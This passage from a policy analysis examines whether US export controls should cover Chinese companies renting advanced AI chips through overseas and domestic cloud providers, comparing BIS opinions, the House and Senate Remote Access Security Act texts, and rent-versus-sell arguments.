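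The company could then ask its Singapore subsidiary to buy the cluster and install it in Johor, Malaysia. The supplier would still need a license under the headquarters test because the subsidiary's parent is in Shanghai, even though suppliers could generally ship to Malaysia without one. BIS's presumption in favor of approving sales outside the embargoed countries does not extend to such a buyer.

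Finally, a Malaysian provider with no Chinese parent could buy the cluster, install it in the same building in Johor and rent all of it to the Shanghai company for three years. The supplier could ship the chips without a license, because BIS required none for that buyer or country. The provider would need no license either, because BIS considered the rental a service. The company's engineers would log in from Shanghai, train the model and download it, as they would have with the subsidiary's cluster. The arrangement would be lawful unless the supplier or provider knew of a use that BIS's separate controls on weapons and military end uses forbid.

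The law thus treats two identical clusters in Johor differently depending on who owns them. A practical reason is that an owner, unlike a tenant, can move the chips to China or resell them. The distinction makes sense as a way to keep the hardware out of China, but it is hard to defend if the aim is to keep Chinese developers from training powerful models.

### What BIS asked in 2023

After the first chip controls, a commenter warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, and asked it to clarify its position in light of the 2009 and 2011 opinions. BIS answered in its October 2023 rule that it was "also concerned" and was still considering a regulatory response, but it did not withdraw the opinions.

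Instead it asked for public comments on what further regulation of IaaS might be warranted, how a provider could tell that a customer was developing a large AI model with both civilian and military uses, and how to keep the disruption to providers small. The request covered customers of any nationality, which made it much broader than the commenter's concern about China.

Two replies from January 2024 show how little support there was for a new rule. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, warned that duplicated authorities and overlapping regulations would probably undermine American leadership. CSET (2024) advised against restricting Chinese customers' access to American providers, partly because few of them seemed to be using it. CSET expected the problem to grow if the chips available in China fell further behind, and the contracts of 2025 and 2026 suggest that it did.

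According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department based its January 2024 proposal for checking cloud customers on two presidential orders, one on malicious cyber activity and one on AI. The proposal did not rely on the EAR, so the department could seek information about foreign customers without deciding whether a rental was an export.

### Whether BIS lacked the power or did not use it

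Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, argues that BIS could not have acted. He says that under current law the agency "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on American chips remotely, according to Latham & Watkins. The best argument for his view is the text of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers. The act lets the government control exports, reexports, in-country transfers and certain activities of US persons, but it does not mention remote access.

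CSET read the same law differently in 2024. It agreed that BIS's controls on items did not reach cloud services, but thought the agency could restrict American providers through existing and new controls on US persons. It also thought the United States had no way to control a foreign provider's services if no US person took part in the sale.

Both views leave out the power of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to attach conditions to the hardware, which it had already used. The company that wrote in 2008 had also asked about computers exported under a license exception, which allows shipment without an individual license if the exporter meets certain terms. One term barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the computers, in person or remotely. BIS replied that the restriction stayed with an exported computer even if its new owner used it only to provide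 a service not subject to the EAR. It exempted clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a user was on. That exemption would not obviously cover a cluster reserved for one customer.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used the same approach. One of its license exceptions, summarized on the legal news site JD Supra, required certain buyers to promise not to transfer the chips outside the United States and 18 allied countries. Selling IaaS access counted as a transfer for this purpose. For shipments above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first chip left. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, so no court tested the condition.

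McCormick's statement is therefore too broad for chips in third countries. BIS could have set conditions on new shipments well before 2026, and its November 2026 rule does so without a new statute. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the rule narrows the agency's old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. McCormick's statement is much closer to the truth for chips inside the United States. BIS has no shipment there to put conditions on, and without a new law it would have to rely on its narrower powers over what US persons do.

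## The case for controlling access like a chip sale

During the House debate on the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga said, "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Most supporters of the bill make some version of this comparison. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reproduces the debate in full.

Supporters of controlling rental argue that a developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own and keep the finished model just as an owner would. If the purpose of banning sales is to limit what Chinese companies can train, leaving rental open defeats much of that purpose.

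Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and people at three other organizations made this case in a letter to Senate leaders on 20 February 2026. Their main example is Tencent's use of Datasection's Blackwell chips. They also cite a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions for human rights violations, used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. They don't say where iFlytek's chips were, so this example is weaker evidence of overseas rental than Tencent's. But it suggests that even a sanctioned company could get computing power as a service.

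A ban on sales also hurts a company more if it has no good substitute for the chips. The letter quotes a vice president of Tencent's cloud business, who called the shortage of chips and computing resources the most severe problem the company had faced in developing AI. If Tencent is that short of chips at home, rented Blackwells probably add to its computing power rather than replace domestic chips it would otherwise have used.

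The letter calls for a control that covers Chinese companies in general, not only military contractors. It cites a CSET review of thousands of AI contracts from the Chinese military, which found that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. A provider that turned away only known defense firms would miss most of these suppliers. The review does not show that any of them trained a military system on rented chips.

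Closing the rental channel could also give the US government more to bargain with, although this argument is not in the letter. Nvidia needs a license to sell H200s to China, so Washington can ask for something in return. But that license gives Washington little leverage if Chinese companies can rent the newer Blackwells in Malaysia without a cap. If renting required a license too, Chinese companies would value H200 licenses more, and Washington could also offer or refuse rental licenses. This only helps if the government is willing to trade, and Moolenaar, who says the most advanced chips are not for sale to China, would presumably not want to offer them.

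### The Remote Access Security Act in Congress

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the first version of the *Remote Access Security Act* in 2024, the trade newsletter WTTL reported. The House passed it on 9 September that year, but it stalled in the Senate. That version listed examples of the dangers it was meant to address, including training AI models that make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, using quantum computers for cyberattacks, and getting access to hacking tools.

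Lawler tried again in April 2025 with H.R. 2683, the *Remote Access Security Act*. As introduced, the bill was broader than its predecessor. It covered any foreign person's access over a network to any item under US jurisdiction, with no need to show a risk, and it let the Commerce Secretary add other forms of access by regulation. The version that reached the House floor required a finding of risk and dropped the Secretary's power to add other forms.

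The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill 51 to 0, and nobody spoke against it in the floor debate. Gabe Amo, the Democrat who managed his party's time, supported it and criticized President Trump for repealing the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement. According to the trade lawyer Scott Wise, the House passed the bill 369 to 22, far more than the two-thirds majority it needed under the fast procedure its sponsors had chosen.

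Some members may have thought they were voting for a narrower bill. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. That definition comes from the Senate's companion bill, but the text before the House applied to foreigners of any nationality.

Republican Senators Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic Senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons had introduced the companion bill, S. 3519, on 17 December 2025. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, as did H.R. 2683 after the House vote. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

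Supporters have also looked to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Members often try to attach other legislation to it because Congress treats it as must-pass. Lawler submitted the whole House text to the House Rules Committee as an amendment in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). His draft is dated 17 June, a day before the committee's deadline for amendments (House Rules Committee, *H.R. 8800*, 2026). The committee chooses which amendments go to the floor, so submitting one does not guarantee a vote. The House passed the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 214 (Office of Congresswoman Kat Cammack, *Congresswoman Kat Cammack Secures Ten Amendments in House-Passed National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

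Other chip bills were ahead in the Senate. *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a July news item on the senator's website, reported that the leaders' package of amendments would include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, but did not mention the Remote Access Security Act. The Chinese embassy objected to the plan, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). As of mid-October, the defense bill had passed the full House but only the Armed Services Committee in the Senate (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

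One of the three favored bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, touches on rentals. It would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress, before licensing exports of less advanced AI chips, that the exports would not facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). This would give officials another reason to refuse a shipment, but it would not give BIS power over the rental itself.

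### What each version would allow

The *Remote Access Security Act* passed by the U.S. House (2026) and the Senate bill of the same name (2025) would both amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the government control remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. But the two bills define remote access very differently.

| Clause | H.R. 2683, as passed by the House | S. 3519, as introduced in the Senate |
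|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Access over a network from anywhere other than the item's location | Access through a cloud infrastructure service from outside the United States and away from the item's location |
| Who is covered | Any foreign person | The governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies located or headquartered there or with an ultimate parent there, and people under those governments' jurisdiction |
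| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Cloud services | Any, including finished software | IaaS only |
| Finding by the Commerce Secretary | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | Use of the item "has demonstrated" such a risk |
| State of mind | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent access, with no lower standard for criminal liability | No special wording |
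| Penalties | Existing penalties, extended to access and its provision | Existing penalties, extended in the same way with one gap |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

Neither bill would ban any rentals by itself. The law firm Freshfields points out in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) that BIS would still have to choose the countries, items and license requirements. The advocacy group FDD Action promises more in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), writing that as a result of the bill foreign adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled technology. It also argues that closing the gap requires know-your-customer checks by cloud providers, but neither bill requires them.

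BIS assigns its classification numbers in the Commerce Control List. The House text also covers the many ordinary products that are not on the list but still fall under US jurisdiction. The Senate text is narrower but not limited to AI chips, because the list also contains many other kinds of hardware and software.

Both versions could apply to Tencent's rental in Osaka, because controlled chips stay under US jurisdiction abroad and Tencent is a Chinese company. If a Brazilian startup rented the same chips, the House text could apply but the Senate text could not. The Senate text also applies only to users outside the United States, so it covers an engineer in Shanghai who logs in to a cluster in Virginia but not a colleague who logs in from an office in California.

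The most important difference between the House and Senate wording may be the required finding. The House wording lets the Commerce Secretary act on a risk that has not yet materialized. Under the Senate wording, officials would have to determine that use of the item has already demonstrated a serious risk, for example because someone used it to train a model that makes biological weapons much easier to produce. Officials might argue that past uses of Nvidia chips show the danger of the whole category. A company that wanted to rent a chip released a month earlier could reply that nobody had yet done anything dangerous with that chip.

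McCormick's office describes his bill more loosely than it is written, leaving out the requirement that the risk to national security must already have been demonstrated. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips abroad. According to his office, the Commerce Department could require a license if it determined that remote access is a risk to national security.

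The Senate text is clearer than the House text about who would have to comply. It regulates "the provision of remote access", which puts the main duty on the cloud provider. The House text regulates remote access by a foreign person, and only some of its clauses also cover providing that access. A rule aimed at providers is easier to enforce, since BIS can threaten their future chip supplies.

Both versions extend the penalties of the 2018 act, which allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. The House text also lets BIS bar a company from using controlled items remotely or providing access to them if it commits a civil violation. The equivalent Senate clause mentions only using them, which is odd because the bill is aimed at providers. A separate Senate clause, on people convicted of certain crimes, does cover providers.

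The Senate bill, S. 3519, would give Congress closer oversight. Both versions would require the Commerce Secretary to inform Congress about planned rules and their economic effects, but the Senate version specifically refers to the competitiveness of the American cloud industry. It would also require a public report within a year on how the law is working, including ways to protect privacy and reduce the cost of compliance.

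### Which cloud services to cover

The Senate bill covers only IaaS, which would make a future rule easy to avoid. Suppose BIS required a license before a Chinese company could rent machines and install its own software on them. The provider could instead offer the same chips as a managed training platform, and the customer would still get the trained model's weights. Because the provider would control the operating system, this service would count as PaaS under the NIST definition that the bill uses, and the rule would not cover it.

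In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS recommends closing this gap by adding PaaS to the Senate definition, including any managed service on which a customer can develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. The proposal would keep the Senate's limit to items on the Commerce Control List. This seems a sensible compromise if the purpose is to control computing power, because a developer that trains a model on a managed platform gets much the same benefit from the chips as one that installs its own operating system.

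The argument is harder to extend to SaaS. Someone who uses an American chatbot from Shanghai is using controlled chips over a network, but cannot start a training job on them or download the model's weights. The House text does not make this distinction. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, reads the bill as covering both SaaS and IaaS, but adds that the required finding of risk may exclude some services. IAPS warns that a very broad law could give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software.

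The House text could also let BIS control who may use American AI models. BIS might restrict access to the chips a model runs on. It might also treat the model itself as the item, because the House definition is not limited to items on the Commerce Control List. The AI Diffusion Rule, now repealed, had put the weights of some closed models on that list.

The government has already tried to restrict particular models. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic it needed a license to export, reexport or transfer two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter was based on controls meant for military-intelligence uses and users. It covered sending a model out of the United States "in any manner", which does not settle whether a foreigner who only types questions into the model has received an export. IAPS assumes Anthropic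 read the letter as covering remote use, because the company shut off access to the models in its applications.

IAPS does not think this is a reason to leave SaaS out of the law. It argues that Congress could use the bill to define what BIS may do about model access, so that officials no longer have to stretch powers written for other purposes. That may be a good reason to legislate on AI models, but most of the bill's sponsors give a different one. Congress could apply the same rules to buying and renting chips without deciding who may use an American chatbot.

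### The Moolenaar and Gottheimer bill

Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. It would amend existing law to let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The sponsors say providers now face serious legal risks if they disclose customers' content or records to the government, presumably because US privacy law limits what a provider may hand over without a court order or the customer's consent.

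The bill's two sponsors describe it differently. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar says it will "require" providers to protect their products by verifying their users' identities. Gottheimer says it gives companies the legal clarity to report bad actors. His description fits a voluntary reporting scheme much better.

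Permission to report would help only if providers had misuse to report. In June 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent controlled chips in most cases, so a provider that learned its customer was Chinese had not necessarily discovered any misuse. The bill also targets American platforms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while most of the largest documented rentals involve foreign operators such as Datasection and Megaspeed. The bill could still be useful alongside a licensing rule, for example if an American provider suspected that a customer had used a front company to avoid needing a license.

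### Whether renting and buying deserve the same treatment

One objection to Huizenga's comparison is that a provider can cut off a rented chip, while a sold one is hard to take back. This makes a rental less risky than a sale, but still riskier than refusing the customer from the start. Suppose a Chinese company rents a large cluster for three years and Washington has the provider end its access after one. The company loses two years of computing that it would have kept if it had bought the chips, but it keeps every model it trained in the first year.

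Equal treatment can mean two things. McCormick says physical possession and remote access should face "equivalent scrutiny" when there is a risk to national security. On this view, officials should have the power to examine both sales and rentals, but they might approve a rental even when they would refuse the sale. Huizenga's slogan goes further, implying that officials should refuse any rental they would refuse as a sale.

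McCormick's version of the argument holds even if rented chips are safer because someone can cut them off. An official can take that into account when deciding on a license, or approve the rental on condition that the provider monitors its use, but needs authority over the rental to do either. Huizenga's version holds only if the ability to cut off access makes too little difference to affect the decision. This is plausible for a training run that lasts three months, but less plausible for a company that needs the chips every day to serve its users, because losing them would interrupt its business immediately.

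Treating rentals like sales would not always mean stricter rules. Since January 2026, BIS has judged applications to sell H200s to China on their merits, so under equal treatment a Chinese company would have the same chance of getting permission to rent an H200 as to buy one. Blocking all rentals of controlled chips while officials may approve some sales would limit rentals more tightly than sales.

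The Senate bill, S. 3519, would leave rentals under looser rules than sales. A supplier needs a license to ship an H100 to Shanghai even if no one has shown that the chip's use caused harm, but the bill would let BIS require a license for a rental only after a finding of harm. The House text treats the two more equally, since a possible future risk is enough for BIS to require a license, but it does so by giving BIS power over many transactions that have nothing to do with AI chips.

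### What a statute would add to the November 2026 rule

Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as "an important step" in a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP. The rule does weaken the case for a new law, because BIS can now limit many overseas rentals by controlling shipments of the chips.

Most importantly, a statute would give BIS authority over chips inside the United States, where there is no export to license. Either version of the bill would let BIS directly regulate a rental in Virginia. It is unclear how useful this power would be in practice, because such rentals leave little evidence. But if overseas providers turn Chinese customers away, those customers could find American data centers more attractive.

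A statute would also help with chips that are already abroad. Once a supplier has delivered a server to Johor, a license requirement for shipments gives BIS much less control over who rents it later. With power over remote access, BIS could require the operator to get a license for a new Chinese customer even if the hardware arrived in 2024. It could also punish the operator directly for serving that customer without a license.

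Cloud companies would also get a clearer legal position. Wise notes that for nearly twenty years they have based their compliance programs on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. The November rule leaves part of that understanding in place, so companies have to work out what the old opinions still cover. A statute would not answer every such question, but it would establish that Congress meant BIS to regulate the service as well as the chip.

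If Congress passes the Senate version unchanged, however, companies might argue that it limits BIS's authority over remote access to IaaS and demonstrated risks, and that the agency cannot use its older powers over shipments to go further. BIS could answer that the November rule controls chip exports, not remote access as such. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence that preserves the agency's existing powers.

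A new law would not guarantee lasting controls either. Both versions would let BIS regulate remote access but not require it to, and a later administration could decline to use the power or withdraw the rules. The Trump administration's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule shows how quickly that can happen. Supporters who want a permanent ban on renting particular chips to Chinese companies would have to persuade Congress to write it into the law.

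## The case for renting rather than selling

On 11 August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from Chinese sales of the H20, a weaker AI chip made for China. Four days later, RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that this gave up leverage, and that American cloud companies should instead keep the chips and charge Chinese customers for remote access. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), published that December, credits the idea to Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who research AI and computing power.

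The argument assumes that Washington will let Chinese companies have some access, as it was doing with the H20. Someone can prefer renting to selling and still think that no access would be even safer. According to AI Frontiers, one advantage of renting is that the US government could forbid providers to serve China at all.

Heim raised the problem well before he proposed this answer. In an interview that Welch and Schneider published as *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (2023), he said that how to keep Chinese developers from using Amazon's or Microsoft's chips over a network was an open question. He also said that companies that provide computing power should bear responsibility for what customers do with it. In May 2023 CSET advised against controlling Chinese users' cloud access, mainly because it did not think such controls were feasible. It added that cloud access might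 let officials write finer controls instead of banning more kinds of chips. Neither Heim nor CSET recommended renting at the time.

By September 2025, Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* had explicitly recommended renting chips rather than selling them. It compares selling a chip to selling a generator, since the manufacturer can't control what the owner powers with it or when the owner replaces it. Renting is like running a utility, which keeps control of supply and price. The article points out that Anthropic and Google both moved most of their AI work off Nvidia's chips without any political reason to do so, and it predicts that Chinese developers will manage the same. Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips can also switch to Huawei's once those are good enough, so a cloud provider controls a customer's computing power only while the customer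 keeps renting.

### Sale and rental compared

Egan and Heim had American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft in mind, but most of the large documented rentals come from providers in third countries.

| | Sale to a company in China | Rental from an American provider | Rental from a third-country provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the chips | The buyer | The provider | The provider, though the customer may have a claim on them |
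| How fast access can end | After years, when the chips wear out or fall behind | At once, if the provider acts | At once, if Washington can get the provider to act |
| What the provider can see | Nothing after delivery, unless the buyer reports it | How much the customer uses and, technically, what it runs | The same, but US agencies have less power to ask for it |
| Who earns the revenue | Nvidia, and the US government under the H200 terms | Nvidia and an American cloud company | Nvidia and a foreign cloud company |
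| What the user keeps afterwards | The chips and the trained models | The trained models | The trained models |

Chips that have been sold keep working after export rules change. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that entered the country before BIS tightened its rules in 2023.

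A seller also has trouble finding out where its chips are. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) proposed that the Commerce Department carry out targeted, in-person checks on end users. Nvidia now has software that can report which country some of its chips are in. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the software seems to work only on Blackwell-class chips, and Nvidia stresses that it cannot use the software to disable a chip. If Nvidia ever sold chips that could be reliably disabled after sale, rental would lose much of its advantage.

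RAND also claims that renting gives more chances to negotiate, because buyers replace their chips only every three or four years, while a rental can be renegotiated at every renewal. This is true of customers that pay by the month. But Tencent's contracts with Datasection run for three years, and a provider with contracts that long would renegotiate about as often as a seller.

The claim about money also depends on which company rents out the chips. RAND counts two streams of revenue, one when a cloud company buys the chips and another when it rents them out. Datasection's contracts suggest that the second can be larger, but that money goes to Datasection, which is based in Tokyo.

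American developers still have to compete with Chinese ones for chips when the Chinese companies rent instead of buying. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in May that chip production had come to limit how fast anyone could build AI data centers. A company that rents 15,000 Blackwells for three years keeps others from using them during that time, as a buyer would.

### Selling H200s under the January 2026 rule

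In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25 percent surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in its rule of 15 January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, but Blackwell chips do not.

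The exporter has to certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for chips, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory has to check the chips' performance, usually on a sample. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to pass through the United States for this testing, and the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff.

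For each product, the volume cap limits the total computing power shipped to China and Macau to half of what US customers have received for domestic use. The Institute for Security and Technology cites researchers who expected this to allow just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026. Phillips-Robins and Tan thought the cap could allow two million. They estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much AI computing power as China, and propose limiting sales so that the ratio stays at 8 or 9 to 1. The licenses were tighter than the cap, allowing a total of 750,000 chips if each of the ten approved buyers bought the reported maximum of 75,000 (The Next Web, *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*).

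The rule also covers renting out the chips inside China, which matters because approved buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent run their own clouds. Suppose Alibaba buys H200s and wants to rent some to a startup in Shanghai. The exporter has to give BIS a list of the intended IaaS customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, so the startup must be on it. Alibaba has to screen its customers to keep military users and companies on the Entity List from getting remote access. It cannot transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees, and it cannot let a barred party use an algorithm trained on the chips.

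As written, these conditions were much stricter than anything a Malaysian provider faced when it rented out Blackwells in early 2026. But Alibaba would be applying them in China, where the Institute for Security and Technology thinks American officials would struggle to audit its compliance. Owners can move chips after they arrive, and shell companies can hide the real users. The same terms would have been easier to check in Johor, so the January rule supports the case for rental only if conditions are attached.

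Case-by-case review also depends on how closely officials look at each case. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published in November 2026, cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) had reported in August that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The January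 rule may help explain why the chips ended up in Hong Kong, because US export law treats the city as part of China, while BIS still presumes it should refuse sales to Chinese companies' data centers in other countries.

Those 600,000 chips have about 16 times the computing power of the Blackwells that Tencent reportedly rents from Datasection. If Washington regretted the sales, it could forbid the owners to use the chips but would have to rely on them to obey.

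### Whether Washington could cut off a tenant

A cloud provider can end a customer's access within minutes. But the clusters in Jakarta and Osaka are run by foreign companies with valuable contracts, and the US government is not a party to those contracts. Its main threat is to stop the providers from getting more chips, which is much weaker against a company that already has all the chips it needs than against one that plans to expand.

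Large prepayments and pledges of equipment, like those between Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and Megaspeed, make it harder to cut a customer off. If the pledge covers a failure to supply computing power, cutting Apex off could give Apex a claim on the equipment. Apex would still need a US license to take over controlled chips, but Megaspeed would have a strong financial reason to resist cutting it off.

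The November 2026 rule, for example, gives data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A customer can use that time to finish a training run and download the model.

Supporters of rental could answer that Washington should set the terms before the chips leave the United States. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology generally thought this "quite doable" for overseas data centers, for example by allowing an export only if the users are screened and the locations approved. They also discussed a tiered system, with strict checks for Blackwells and broader access to older chips. Under such terms, INF Tech's rental in Jakarta would have been much closer to the arrangement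 Egan and Heim proposed.

### What American agencies might learn

Tan argues that rental can be a source of intelligence because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the United States. The government has no such access to chips in a Chinese company's own data center.

Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy, though Tan notes that they are technically able to. Even without inspecting a customer's work, providers can estimate the maximum size of a training run from their billing records, which show how many chips the customer used and for how long. A developer that spread its work over several providers would be harder to track.

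This legal power applies to American providers, but most of the large documented rentals are from foreign ones, which weakens the argument. If Chinese companies choose foreign providers to avoid American intelligence agencies, as Tan suspects, the customers who most interest those agencies may be the least likely to use a cloud the agencies can see into. The US review of overseas rentals in August 2026 also suggests that the government still lacked complete information after years of open rental. The agencies may know more than they share, and Tan treats the value of the intelligence as an open question.

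### Holding the cut-off in reserve

Tan expects that Washington will eventually have to restrict cloud access, but sees a reason for having waited, since the government "can pull this lever only once". While a Chinese company can rent Blackwells, it has less reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips or to put up with their faults. A company cut off in a crisis would immediately lose computing power that might take years to replace. If Washington acted several years earlier, the company would use those years to adapt, and Washington would have little access left to withdraw when the crisis came.

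The effects of earlier controls give this some support. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* concludes that the Biden administration's restrictions "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) shares this concern but recommends selling chips. Its reasoning also counts against closely supervised rental, because a customer that American officials watch and can cut off at any time has reason to look for another supplier. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that every added layer of monitoring or conditions can shorten how long American companies have influence over Chinese AI.

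The case for waiting is weaker if Beijing pushes its companies toward Chinese chips whatever Washington does. Beijing limited H200 imports while those companies were short of computing power, which suggests that it does. Waiting would then do little to preserve American leverage, and Chinese developers would train more models on rented chips in the meantime. The argument holds only if open rental slows Chinese chipmaking enough to make up for those models, which is very hard to measure.

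The threat of a cut-off also has to be believable. Two administrations had let the rentals continue, so a Chinese company could reasonably have doubted that Washington would act. An official planning a cut-off during a crisis would also have to expect China to retaliate. Tan recalls that when the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing limited exports of rare earths, metals that the American defense industry needs for magnets. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year.

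By early November 2026, though, Chinese companies believed that restrictions were coming and hurried to reserve capacity abroad. This is a problem because the measure is supposed to work best when the other side is unprepared, and a government that acts through published rules and license deadlines will find it hard to surprise anyone.

The US government restricted remote access without waiting for a crisis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to existing controls on shipments, which is nearly the opposite of preferring rental to sale. But a Chinese company that loses access to a cluster in Johor can still look for one in Virginia, where an American provider would own the chips and US agencies would have the most power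 to monitor their use. This arrangement is close to what Egan and Heim recommended in 2025.

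## The case for leaving access open

Nvidia makes money on a chip whether a Chinese company buys it or rents it from a Malaysian provider that bought it. Rental controls therefore threaten the business Nvidia kept under sales controls. Tan reports that in public, though, Nvidia talks about keeping foreign developers locked into American technology.

Software ties most AI developers to Nvidia's chips. They write their code using CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Every program they share also makes Nvidia's chips more useful to others. If Washington cuts Chinese developers off from those chips, they have to write for Chinese chips instead, and the software for Chinese chips improves. Developers elsewhere may then find Chinese chips good enough to buy. These effects don't depend on who owns the hardware, so renting should keep developers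 on Nvidia's chips about as well as selling does.

Supporters of controls reply that access also helps Chinese developers catch up. Tan describes their fear that Chinese companies will use American computing power to match American models, perhaps more cheaply, and then take the market from American developers. Access divides the American AI industry because chip makers gain from Chinese demand while model developers face Chinese competition. Anthropic, one of those developers, urged Washington in May 2026 to secure a lead of one to two years. It named offshore rental as one of the ways Chinese labs had kept up, according to the South China Morning Post. An Nvidia executive answered that the company asks buyers where their data center is, demands documents and turns some away. Those checks address smuggling, but a provider that openly planned to rent to Tencent in Osaka could have passed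 them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a chip makers' trade group, objected to the earlier AI Diffusion Rule. Its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) complained of "onerous licensing requirements" and said the group was "deeply disappointed". That rule restricted shipments to most of the world, so the complaint applies only partly to a control aimed at Chinese customers. But Brookings' *An unexpected opening for US-Brazil tech cooperation* describes the Trump administration's policy of selling American AI abroad as a package of chips, software, cloud services and data centers. Opponents of restricting cloud access can fairly say that conditions on cloud services make the package harder to sell.

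### Screening costs and lost customers

Cloud companies complain more about paperwork, as the software association SIIA did when BIS asked for comments in 2023. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the November 2026 rule requires overseas data centers serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries to identify their end users. Tan expects providers to do most of the customer vetting.

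The burden of checking customers depends on the business. Datasection, with $1.2 billion in contracts from one customer, can easily afford to investigate that customer. A general cloud company with thousands of small accounts cannot investigate each one as closely. Tan suggests starting with companies linked to the Entity List and auditing other customers only when they rent more than a certain amount of computing power, which would spare most small accounts.

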